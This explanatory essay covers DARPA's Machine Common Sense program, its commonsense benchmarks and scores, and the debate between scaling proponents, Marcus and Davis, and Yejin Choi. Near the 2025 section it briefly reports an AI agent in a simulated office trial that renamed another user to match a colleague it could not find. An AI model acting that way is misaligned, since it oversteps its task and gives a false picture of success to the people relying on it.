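# What DARPA's Machine Common Sense program showed about whether language models have common sense

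## What the program tested and how early its targets were met

Machine Common Sense was a four-year research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA announced it in October 2018 and put David Gunning in charge. It aimed to give computers common sense, meaning the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that nearly all adults share, and the ability to reason with it. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018) gives the example of asking whether an elephant can fit through a doorway. Nearly anyone can answer without looking it up. Likewise, a person who hears "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" understands that the speaker was flying, not the canyon.

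People seldom state the obvious, so common-sense knowledge is hard to collect. Gunning reviewed two earlier attempts. Cyc, then 35 years old, tried to write common sense by hand as logical rules. It covered many topics, but Gunning judged it brittle because its black-or-white symbols never quite fit the concepts people use. NELL, a program that had run continuously since January 2010, pulled facts from the Web instead. It had gathered 120 million, such as which team won a hockey trophy, but Gunning thought such systems could do little beyond looking up simple answers.

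DARPA's *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), the call for proposals published five days after Gunning's paper, divided the work into two tracks.

One track aimed to build computer models that matched the understanding of an 18-month-old child. Psychologists study what infants know by showing them impossible events, such as one solid object passing through another, and measuring their surprise. DARPA wanted models that would signal surprise in a comparable way, learn about new objects from experience and eventually solve problems. For the surprise tests, the target rose from 30% of a list of infant milestones in the program's first year to 80% in its fourth. The models were to work from videos and simulated scenes, so this track has little direct bearing on language models.

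The other track does bear on language models. DARPA asked for a system that would learn by reading the Web, "like a research librarian", and build up knowledge comparable to that of an average American adult in 2018. DARPA left the method open, so teams could enter knowledge by hand, extract it from text, gather it from online workers or use machine learning.

To measure progress, DARPA turned to the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which was developing a group of commonsense benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key that researchers use to compare systems. The institute kept the final test questions hidden, ran the programs that teams submitted, and showed each team only its score. A cap on attempts made it harder to tune a system to the hidden questions. DARPA expected every team in this track to take the tests twice a year.

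### The five question sets

The call listed five sets, and only the first existed when it went out. That was SWAG, which DARPA called "Commonsense Natural Language Inference". Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, took captions from videos and films and turned them into 113,000 questions about what happens next. In one of them, a woman on a stage takes a seat at a piano. There are four possible continuations:

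- she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll
- she smiles with someone as the music plays
- she is in the crowd, watching the dancers
- she nervously sets her fingers on the keys (correct)

In most questions the right ending is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

DARPA planned a second set of the same kind with images. This is probably the benchmark in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), known as VCR. It uses stills from films, including some from a collection that DARPA had named as a source. One still shows a person pointing a gun at another, and the system must choose the reason from four options. The correct one is that two of the people are robbing a bank and the person at gunpoint is its manager. The system must then pick the right justification for that answer, again from four options.

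The third set, usually called abductive NLI (natural language inference), tests abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation. In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), each question gives the beginning and end of a story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one question, Carl goes to a store, desperate for flour tortillas, and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude, or the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. A rude cashier is the more likely reason for a random shopper to leave annoyed, so the reader has to combine Carl's goal with his mood to see that the missing flour tortillas are the better explanation. The set is meant to test that combination.

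*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests physical knowledge. For each question, workers described a practical goal, a way to reach it and a similar way that would fail. For example, one goal is to find something lost on a carpet, and the choices are to cover the end of the vacuum cleaner with a solid seal or with a hair net. The hair net is right because it lets air through and catches the object. As in this example, the two choices often differ by only a word or two.

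The last set, Social IQa, covers people's motives, feelings and likely actions, and each question has three choices. In an example from *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), Alex has spilled freshly made food all over the floor, and the question is whether Alex will next want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess.

### What the targets required

DARPA had the same targets for every set: 50% correct in the first year, 60% in the second, 70% in the third and 80% in the fourth. It presented them as the pace of progress it expected from the technology and did not intend to base funding decisions mainly on them.

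A fixed percentage target requires more knowledge on some test sets than on others, because the score from guessing depends on the number of choices. Guessing yields 25% on SWAG and VCR, 33.3% on Social IQa, and 50% on abductive NLI and PIQA. Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. With *n* choices per question, the expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. Solving for *k* gives *k* = (*ns* − 1)/(*n* − 1), the share of answers the test-taker must know to reach a given score.

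| Year | Target | Must know, two choices | Must know, three choices | Must know, four choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 47% |
| 3 | 70% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 73% |

Random guessing would have met the first-year target on abductive NLI and PIQA, where each question has two options. On those two sets, a test-taker who knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest could expect to meet even the final, fourth-year target of 80%. That target was close to human performance on Social IQa, where people scored 84.4%, but further below it on PIQA, where they scored 94.9%.

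### How the targets fell

The systems that reached these numbers were language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict words. The first important one was Google's BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it to fill in missing text, using 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia with 15% hidden at random. Nothing in this first stage of training was specific to common sense.

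The second stage was fine-tuning, which is further training of a language model on example questions from one task. For SWAG, Devlin and colleagues joined the opening of each question to each of its four endings, had the network compute a score for every pairing, and adjusted the network until the right endings tended to score highest. SWAG supplies 73,000 training questions, separate from the ones used for the final score. Fine-tuning is fast enough that anyone starting from the finished language model could repeat any result in the BERT paper in about an hour on a single specialized processor.

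BERT scored 86.3% on SWAG. The best system Zellers and colleagues tested when they introduced the dataset scored 59.2%, and GPT, an early OpenAI language model, scored 78.0%. The usually quoted human score of 88% is the majority vote of five online workers. One expert working alone scored 85%. Both human scores are based on only 100 questions and have a margin of error of about six points either way, so they don't show whether BERT did better or worse than people on this test.

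The BERT paper appeared in October 2018, the same month as DARPA's call. DARPA planned to start work in June 2019 and hoped for a score of 80% in the fourth year. A system from outside the program had passed 80% on the one set that was ready about eight months before the planned start.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, who had made SWAG, responded with a harder test, *HellaSwag* (2019). It kept the four-choice format but used wrong endings chosen to be hard for BERT to reject. People scored 95.6% on the new questions. BERT scored 47.3%, below even DARPA's first-year target, so the change of test set it back more than two years on DARPA's schedule.

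The other sets gave less resistance. The papers that introduced them reported starting scores of 64.5% on Social IQa, 65.1% on the first stage of VCR, 68.9% on abductive NLI and 77.1% on PIQA. All four exceed the second-year target, and these were the scores that the researchers offered as evidence of how hard their questions were. (On VCR's full two-stage task, where a system must get both the answer and the justification right, the best model managed 44.0% against 85.0% for people.)

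About a year into the program, Matt Turek, who ran it after Gunning, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that some teams had already met most of the program's goals on the existing benchmarks. He attributed this to the rapid improvement of large language models, but added, "That doesn't mean that they've learned common sense." He thought multiple-choice and true-or-false questions reveal less than tasks in which a system has to produce its own answer. But such answers are hard to score in large numbers, as machine learning requires.

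Turek's remark deserves some weight because program managers rarely discount their own programs' good results. It is still a judgment about what the scores mean. Turek did not dispute the scores, which kept rising.

The clearest published record of how far scores rose is *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021), which describes UNICORN, a model built at the Allen Institute for AI and partly funded by Machine Common Sense. The researchers started from T5, a general-purpose language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), about 30 times as many as the larger version of BERT. They fine-tuned it on six commonsense benchmarks together, four of which appear in the table below, and then trained it further on individual benchmarks before testing it on them.

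| Question set | Guessing | Best model when introduced | UNICORN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 47.3% | 93.9% | 95.6% |
| Abductive NLI | 50% | 68.9% | 87.3% | 91.4% |
| PIQA | 50% | 77.1% | 90.1% | 94.9% |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 64.5% | 83.2% | 84.4% |

All four scores are above 80%. UNICORN came out in March 2021, 21 months after the program's planned start. DARPA's schedule called for 60% at that point. On these sets, a fine-tuned language model met the fourth-year target more than two years early. Its basic design did not use the librarian-like store of knowledge that DARPA had pictured.

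UNICORN had trained on thousands of questions in the same format as each test, often written by the same pool of workers, so its scores show what a language model can do after practice on a particular kind of question, but not how it would handle an everyday problem in an unfamiliar form. The gap between UNICORN and people on the two-choice sets is also wider than it looks, because guessing raises both scores. By the formula above, UNICORN's 87.3% on abductive NLI corresponds to knowing about 75% of the answers, against 83% for people, which widens the gap from four points to eight.

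UNICORN takes only text, so its results leave out the image-based set. The 80% target covered that set too, so the four scores don't show when, or whether, a team in the program reached it. The table's scores also come from research papers, not from the twice-yearly evaluations that DARPA had planned. DARPA's program page, *MCS*, describes the aims of both tracks but gives no results for either.

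The question sets have stayed in use well past the program's planned four years. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) includes HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa among four widely used tests of common sense in language models.

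## Is scale enough? The scaling view against Marcus and Davis

The scaling view is the claim that larger models trained on more data will acquire common sense without a new kind of design. If it is right, researchers need neither Cyc's hand-written rules nor a separate store of facts. Models that were not trained on commonsense test questions are better evidence for this view than UNICORN is.

### The case for scale

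Text indirectly conveys much of the obvious knowledge that writers leave unstated. For example, few writers mention that soup runs through a fork, but in stories a diner with soup and no spoon asks for one. A network has to learn such regularities to predict the next word well, and with more text and more parameters it can learn rarer ones.

The best early evidence is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It gives results for eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. For the scores below, the researchers did no fine-tuning and showed the models no solved examples. Each model's answer was the option whose words it gave the highest probability.

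| Parameters | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 33.7% | 64.6% |
| 2.7 billion | 62.8% | 75.6% |
| 13 billion | 70.9% | 78.5% |
| 175 billion | 78.9% | 81.0% |
| People | 95.6% | 94.9% |

Without any task-specific training or examples, the largest GPT-3 model beat the fine-tuned BERT on HellaSwag by more than 30 percentage points. Its score of 81.0% on PIQA beat the previous best for a fine-tuned system, 79.4%. It also beat DARPA's fourth-year target in May 2020, before the program's first year was due to end.

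OpenAI's researchers called the PIQA curve "relatively shallow". The two-choice format accounts for some of that flatness. Corrected for guessing with the formula given earlier, the PIQA scores correspond to knowing 29% of the answers at the smallest model size and 62% at the largest, compared with 12% and 72% on HellaSwag. Still, going from 2.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, a 65-fold increase, added only 5.4 points on PIQA and left GPT-3 almost 14 points below people. If each further 65-fold increase added the same 5.4 points, closing the gap by size alone would take a model more than 40,000 times larger than GPT-3. UNICORN, with a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, scored higher after fine-tuning, so size was not the only way to improve. OpenAI also warned that GPT-3's training text might have contained some PIQA material.

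*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) adds another caveat. The researchers tested Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, and several smaller models trained on the same data, first with the full question and then with only the answer options. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the larger models did better even without the question, so some of their gain came from patterns in the options. Scores rose faster with the question than without it. The difference was large on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, but smaller on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Larger models were therefore better at these tests, but by less than the rise in raw scores suggests.

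The scaling view also has an argument from history, which Scott Alexander made in June 2022 in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argued that critics find simple questions that a new model gets wrong and conclude that it lacks real intelligence, then move on to harder questions when a bigger model answers the first ones a year or two later. His main example was a set of prompts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published in January 2020 to show the failings of GPT-2. GPT-2 continued a sentence about adding one trophy to two others by giving a total of five. Alexander put nine of the failed prompts to the newest version of GPT-3 and counted between five and seven good answers, depending on how strictly he graded. He also tried a similar question for each prompt, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's wording.

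Others had done the same with the original GPT-3. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports good answers to all the prompts its writer retried, and credits Gwern Branwen, an essayist and another proponent of scaling, with doing this more thoroughly. However, the writer framed the questions as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, described as someone who answers clearly and correctly, whereas Marcus had given GPT-2 no such help.

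In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander added an argument about size. GPT-2 had roughly 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 roughly 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible. By that estimate, GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than a brain, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what a brain-sized model would do. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats GPT-3's errors as proof that scaling fails, but it gives little reason to think scaling succeeds. Alexander put his own confidence in the underlying theory at close to 50-50.

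### What Marcus and Davis say is missing

Marcus often writes with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote a textbook on commonsense reasoning in 1990. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, they argued that a language model learns how words relate to other words and infers nothing from them about the world. One of their prompts described a thirsty person with a bad cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Their explanation was that phrases like this often follow passages about someone drinking a liquid they can't smell. A person would think about the two juices and conclude that the mixture is harmless.

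Marcus and Davis describe their alternative most clearly in *Has AI found a new Foundation* (2021), a response to Stanford researchers who had proposed large pretrained models as a foundation for AI. The paper lists seven requirements. One is a cognitive model, a record of the people and things in a situation that the system updates as events unfold. A household robot would use it to keep track of what is in the house. Another is knowledge in a reusable form. A system that stores the fact that most people in Warsaw speak Polish should be able to infer that Lech from Warsaw probably speaks it, and that a visitor might want to learn some. Marcus and Davis also ask for a basic framework of time, space and causality, and for the ability to reason from all this to new conclusions.

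Marcus and Davis anticipated the reply that GPT-3 has the knowledge and the prompt merely confuses it. GPT-3 did correctly pick "safe" when they presented the juice story as a multiple-choice question about whether a mixture is dangerous. They answered that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. Davis later found a neater example, published in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022), a collection he described as somewhat cherry-picked for failure. When asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, GPT-3 allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow, but it said no when asked whether a dead cow named Bess would ever be alive again.

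These examples are good evidence that language models are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the remedy is an explicit cognitive model, because Marcus and Davis have no such system with comparable results. They published a symbolic model of how people reason about containers, but later called it "hardly elegant" and said it dealt with one small part of the problem.

### The GPT-3 tests and the reruns

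The juice story is one of 157 tests. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts for them in August 2020. He ran nearly every prompt at two settings, so the 157 tests cover only about 80 different prompts. At "temperature 0", GPT-3 always returns its most probable continuation. The other setting, which Summers-Stay preferred for his own work, adds some randomness.

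In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published every result and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard for language models, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those the game handled well without keeping a record of them. The tally therefore can't show how often GPT-3 failed at everyday reasoning, and they asked other researchers not to use it as a benchmark.

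The full list does show how much the answers depended on the setting. One prompt described a dining table too wide for a doorway. At temperature 0, GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half, which is the answer MIT Technology Review printed. At the other setting, its solution was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In another prompt, an eight-year-old's mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo when the child was born. GPT-3 placed the birth in Barcelona at temperature 0 and in Tokyo at the other setting. Of the six examples printed in the magazine, at least two had an acceptable answer at the setting the article left out. A believer in scaling can take this as a sign that GPT-3 had the knowledge, but the same results support just as well the complaint that no one could rely on it.

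In *My Bet*, Alexander gave those six printed prompts to the 2022 version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6. It now suggested removing the legs of the table. It still suggested that a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court, but added that this would normally be inappropriate, and Alexander gave it half credit.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning the whole set, which came to 80 prompts without duplicates. GPT-3 succeeded on 50% of them, up from 45% in 2020. The bizarre digressions had mostly gone, and the remaining errors were subtler. In one, a meeting that began at 3:30 ran for over an hour, and the narrator still caught a 4:30 train. Some answers had got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log that starts with six, loses two and gains three, GPT-3 correctly gave seven in 2020 but gave five in 2022.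 Alexander couldn't have noticed this, because he had retested only prompts that GPT-3 had failed.

That criticism is correct, and it matters more for a system whose answers vary from run to run, since some failed prompts will come out right on a second try even if the system hasn't improved. But the full rerun is weak evidence too. Both sides graded their own tests, and a five-point difference on 80 prompts could easily be chance, so the result is consistent with either no progress or a good deal of it.

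In a broader reply on his blog, *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly. He attributed this to more data on how people string words together, and saw no reason to think that the systems had gained a cognitive model of the world.

Alexander doubted that people have a world model in the sense Marcus meant. He asked a five-year-old the questions he had put to GPT-3, and the child got 73% right against the model's 63%. He concluded that the ability to model the world develops gradually out of simpler pattern-matching, in children and perhaps in neural networks, and is not a separate part that a system either has or lacks. One child and fifteen questions are weak evidence, but the argument does expose a gap in Marcus's case. He infers from foolish mistakes that a system has no world model, yet young children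 also make foolish mistakes, and few people would say that they have no model of the world.

In January 2025, Davis and Marcus granted in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later* that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but they reported new ones, mostly about space and motion. An OpenAI model that Davis tested answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth, and it confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. They also cited a trial of AI agents on simulated office work, in which an agent couldn't find the colleague it needed on the chat system and renamed another user to match. They concluded that developers can fix any single example, but new ones keep appearing because nobody has a general solution.

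### What would count against each side

Both sides expected this pattern. Alexander predicted that the old errors would disappear, and Marcus and Davis predicted that new ones would appear, so each could claim to have been right. The dispute is substantive only if at least one side rules out some possible result.

In 2022, Marcus offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same. The bet would have settled little, since two experts with unlimited attempts can probably find mistakes in any system and in most people. Marcus also wrote that he could "retire" if language models without added symbolic parts stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, but he didn't name a score that would show this.

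Alexander made a more exact prediction. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible standard. If no model has done that by 2030, it will count against his view, though he allowed a 34% chance of that outcome.

A better test than either would use questions fixed in advance and chosen without checking which ones models fail, and people would answer the same questions. If language models kept matching adults on new sets of such questions, Marcus and Davis would struggle to argue that something essential was missing. If a clear gap remained as models grew, the scaling view would be hard to defend.

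Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some can write and run computer code, as Davis and Marcus noted of OpenAI's o1. When such a system succeeds, it is hard to tell how much of its success is due to scale. Marcus had also explicitly exempted models combined with symbolic systems from his criticism.

### Fresh questions in 2026

No published test quite meets that standard, but several come closer than reruns of old prompts. The best known has a single question, in which someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. They have to drive, because the car must be there. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published in early 2026 by a company that sells access to AI models, 42 of the 53 said to walk. The tester, posting as felix089, then asked each model ten more times, and only five models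 were right every time. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right.

Skeptics took the failures as proof that AI isn't very intelligent, while defenders, IBM reports, blamed the question for leaving too much unsaid. Opper's control group gives the defenders some support, because only 71.5% of its 10,000 people chose to drive. But a model that answers "walk" ten times out of ten still does far worse than people.

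Some language models still failed the carwash test after it was publicized. In May 2026 the blogger chorrocks scored 51 runs in *The Carwash Test, Part II* and counted 21 outright failures. Four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word when their step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) extended the idea to 100 questions in 20 categories. One question is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, and another is whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the fix or call the provider. In March 2026, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 39.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3% with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Newer models have since replaced all three.

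The scaling view predicts gains like the 31-point jump between the two OpenAI models, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of better training. Size made little difference among the Claude models. The smallest, Haiku 4.5, scored 74.3%, six points below the best.

BrainBench can't show how far these models were from human performance, because Tang had no formal human baseline. The questions are supposed to be trivial for any adult, but so is the car wash question, which more than a quarter of Opper's control group got wrong. Tang also built the categories from failures people had already reported, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

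The results for single categories are even less reliable. Each category has five questions, so one question is worth 20 points. The paper describes ten runs per question but reports 300 responses per model, which is three runs of 100 questions. If there were three runs, GPT-5.4's 26.7-point drop on naive physics with extended thinking is a difference of four responses out of 15. That is too few to support Tang's suggestion that longer reasoning can lead models to abandon correct answers.

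SimpleBench does have a human baseline, though it comes from only nine people. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the test has 213 questions about space, time and social situations, some of them trick questions, with six options each. Its designers meant them to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time. The nine people, who answered only some of the questions, averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and by November 2025 the SimpleBench leaderboard had Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. Claude Fable reached 81.9% in June 2026, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. In mid-November SimpleBench still listed it as the top model, under a heading that said people remain ahead. The gap on this test had shrunk from 42 points to 1.8 in about two years, and 1.8 points is too small to show that people are ahead when so few were tested.

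All of these tests are in text, and Marcus and Davis's deepest doubt is whether models connect words to anything physical. A test from September 2026 addresses that doubt more directly. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler gave language models control of the steering, accelerator and brakes of a real Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones, with a human supervisor ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts within one conversation, so it could learn from its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol never got beyond 6% of the course, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 45% on its third attempt. GPT-6 Astra covered 49% on its first attempt and finished on its second, taking over five minutes to drive 135 meters, which is well below walking pace.

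One slow lap doesn't establish the reliability that Marcus and Davis ask for, and following cones requires only a small part of common sense. But in 2020 they wrote that GPT-3 had no sense at all of how words relate to the world, and it is hard to see how a system with no such sense could have steered the car to the finish.

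## Yejin Choi's view of common sense as AI's dark matter

Yejin Choi is a computer scientist who led commonsense research at the Allen Institute for AI during DARPA's program. Like Marcus and Davis, she doubts that scale is enough, but she rejects their remedy. She thinks people can write down much of the missing knowledge in ordinary sentences and teach it to a language model.

Choi calls common sense the dark matter of language and intelligence. Astronomers can't see dark matter but infer it from its gravitational pull on things they can see. In a 2024 Quanta Magazine interview, *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?*, Choi described common sense as the unspoken rules of the physical and social world. These rules affect how people use and interpret language, but they are hard to write down.

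The New Yorker's *Can Computers Learn Common Sense?* recounts one of Choi's examples, the headline "Cheeseburger stabbing". Readers assume that one person stabbed another in a quarrel over a cheeseburger. Grammatically, the cheeseburger could also be the victim or the weapon, and only the reader's knowledge of cheeseburgers rules that out.

In comments to The New Yorker, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, also called common sense AI's dark matter. Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* repeated the phrase in 2020, two years before it appeared as a keynote title on Choi's list of talks.

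If common sense mostly goes unstated, text is a skewed record of the world. People write about what is unusual or worth mentioning and leave out what everyone knows, which researchers call reporting bias. Choi's example is that anyone who trusted the internet would think people inhale more than they exhale. Believers in scaling can reply that text still implies what it doesn't state, as in the earlier example of the diner who asks for a spoon. Lourie and colleagues, who include Choi, accept that common sense appears implicitly in text and that language models learn much of it that way, so the disagreement is about how much the models miss.

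### Her double role in the program

Choi co-wrote the papers that introduced HellaSwag and all five question sets described earlier. She also co-wrote the paper on UNICORN, which set records on several of these tests. Having helped write the tests was an advantage, because people who write a test know its design better than their competitors do. That advantage can't explain the general rise in scores, because systems from Google and OpenAI improved on the same tests.

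Choi was also quick to criticize the multiple-choice format. She told Communications of the ACM that completing sentences was a better task than teaching AI "to cheat better on multiple-choice questions". Her lab built an alternative called TuringAdvice, in which programs write replies to people asking for advice on Reddit. When The New Yorker reported on it, human evaluators preferred the best AI reply to the best human one only 15% of the time. Choi's criticism is more credible because it applies to her own benchmarks, but it also favors COMET, her group's best-known system, which writes its answers instead of choosing them.

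### Sentences instead of logic

Choi set out her position most fully in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (Choi, 2022), an essay for the journal Daedalus. Her main example is a drawing of two monsters running through a tunnel. Viewers see one chasing the other, and think the chaser looks hostile and the other afraid, although the two faces are identical. They reach this interpretation without first considering whether the monsters are standing on one foot, and would change it if they learned that the monsters were practicing a dance.

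She argues that formal logic is a poor fit for this kind of reasoning. Deduction yields only what the premises guarantee, whereas the viewer makes a likely guess that goes beyond the picture. Her bigger objection is that someone has to supply the concepts and rules in advance, and nobody knows how to do that for the full range of everyday situations. Attaching probabilities to the rules allows for uncertainty but doesn't supply the missing rules. Natural language can already describe nearly any situation, and online workers can add sentences to a collection without any training in logic.

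Doug Lenat, who created Cyc, took the opposite view. He told Communications of the ACM that a system that can't reason logically doesn't have common sense, and that simple links between two concepts can't capture what one person expects another to believe or want. Sentences can, so this second objection is weaker against Choi's method than against simple graphs, but a system that stores a sentence still has to draw the right conclusions from it.

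Choi also disagrees with Marcus and Davis here. They want a system that applies its stored facts reliably, as in their Warsaw example. Choi accepts a network whose guesses are usually right, and she doubts that knowledge and reasoning are separate. Working out why someone stacks kindling, for example, mostly means remembering what people do with kindling.

Choi disagrees with the scaling view most clearly in the abstract of her keynote *Common Sense* (Choi, 2023). She grants that larger models do better on leaderboards, but says even the largest still make nonsensical errors. She argues that smaller models from universities can compete if researchers give them commonsense knowledge and better ways to reason when answering.

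DeLorean, a method from her group, is an example of the second. A language model normally writes from left to right, so it has trouble using a later event to explain an earlier one. DeLorean drafts an explanation, adjusts the draft's internal representation to fit the known ending, and repeats both steps. The model's parameters stay fixed, so all the extra computation happens while it is answering.

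### How COMET works

COMET is Choi's main example of adding knowledge. It starts from a knowledge graph, a store of facts written as links between concepts, such as "napping causes energy". Her group's graph, ATOMIC, covers everyday events with if-then statements about what a person who does something probably wanted, or how they will feel afterward. By 2022 it had more than 1.3 million entries, which Choi described as a textbook for neural networks.

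In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) took a language model already trained on ordinary text and fine-tuned it on the graph. The model received an event and a type of link, such as what the person wanted, and learned to write the rest of the entry. COMET can then write inferences about events that the graph doesn't contain. Given "PersonX gives PersonY some pills", it predicted that PersonX wanted to help.

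Human evaluators judged 77.5% of COMET's new ATOMIC-style inferences plausible, compared with 86% of the entries that people had written. COMET could also handle ungrammatical wording. When a reporter typed "Daddy goed to work", it suggested that Daddy wanted to make money. Cyc would have needed someone to enter "goed" as a form of "went".

The most famous demonstration came in October 2019, when Marcus gave GPT-2 a sentence about stacking kindling and logs in a fireplace and dropping some matches. The sentence ended "you typically start a", and GPT-2 added "ick". On another try it added "irc channel full of people". Marcus posted the results on Twitter, and Choi saw them less than an hour before she was due to speak about COMET. She typed in "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches" and asked for Gary's reasons. COMET gave ten, not all of them sensible, but the first two were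 that he wanted to start a fire and to make a fire. ATOMIC had no entry about stacking kindling and logs, so COMET hadn't simply looked up the answer.

The two systems took slightly different tests. GPT-2 had to finish a sentence about what happens, while COMET had to list a person's motives, which is what its fine-tuning had taught it to do. One of the answers Choi later offered as a success is also a little odd. COMET answered that Gary would have needed "to get a lighter" before starting the fire, although he already had matches. The example shows that fine-tuning on everyday facts can carry over to an event outside the graph, but one prompt isn't enough to tell how often it does.

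Marcus replied that COMET guessed decently but not consistently, and that no network of this kind really knows that matches and logs make a fire. Choi partly agreed, telling Quanta Magazine that COMET "relies on surface patterns", but she saw its skill with them as a strength and wanted to give it more informative ones. By this point, she and Marcus disagreed mainly about whether learning more patterns would be enough for common sense.

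### Does added knowledge help?

If a knowledge graph supplies what ordinary text leaves out, training on one should raise scores on commonsense tests. Lourie and colleagues tried this with ATOMIC and ConceptNet, another widely used graph. They trained a 770-million-parameter version of T5 on a question set and a graph at the same time. For each link in the graph, the model had to predict either end when given the other.

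The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, in which the researchers used the other five question sets instead of a graph. CosmosQA contains questions about short everyday narratives.

| Question set | Trained alone | With ATOMIC | With ConceptNet | With both graphs | With the other five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive NLI | 77.8 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.4 |
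| CosmosQA | 81.9 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| HellaSwag | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 81.3 |
| PIQA | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Social IQa | 73.8 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| WinoGrande | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 72.1 |

The graphs made little difference. Lourie and colleagues concluded that only Social IQa benefited, perhaps because its makers had used ATOMIC to write the questions. They suggested that the graphs helped so little because their entries weren't in question-and-answer form, and because they required the model to write an answer, whereas the tests required it to choose one.

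The last column suggests that the training method was also a reason. Mixing in the other question sets didn't help much either, and it lowered the WinoGrande score by almost five points. Those sets helped more when the researchers trained on them first and on the target set afterward, which raised PIQA to 82.2% and Social IQa to 75.5%. They didn't try that order with the graphs, and said it might give a different result. T5 may also have already learned much of the graphs' content from ordinary text, as the scaling view would predict. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but it gives Choi's claim no real support.

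*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) gave Choi's side a better result later that year. The researchers had GPT-3 generate millions of statements about causes, effects and intentions, for example that Lindsay has to apply before getting a job offer, and trained a second model as a critic to filter out the poor ones. The resulting knowledge graph beat the human-written ATOMIC on size, quality and variety. They then trained a model a hundredth the size of GPT-3 on statements of this kind. According to The New Yorker, human evaluators found 88% of its completions sensible, against 73% for GPT-3.

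This supports Choi's claim that a small model with selected knowledge can beat a much larger one, at least on the kind of completion it was trained on. But the knowledge came from GPT-3, which had learned it from ordinary text despite reporting bias. A believer in scaling could fairly say that the large model already had the common sense and the critic only made it more reliable.

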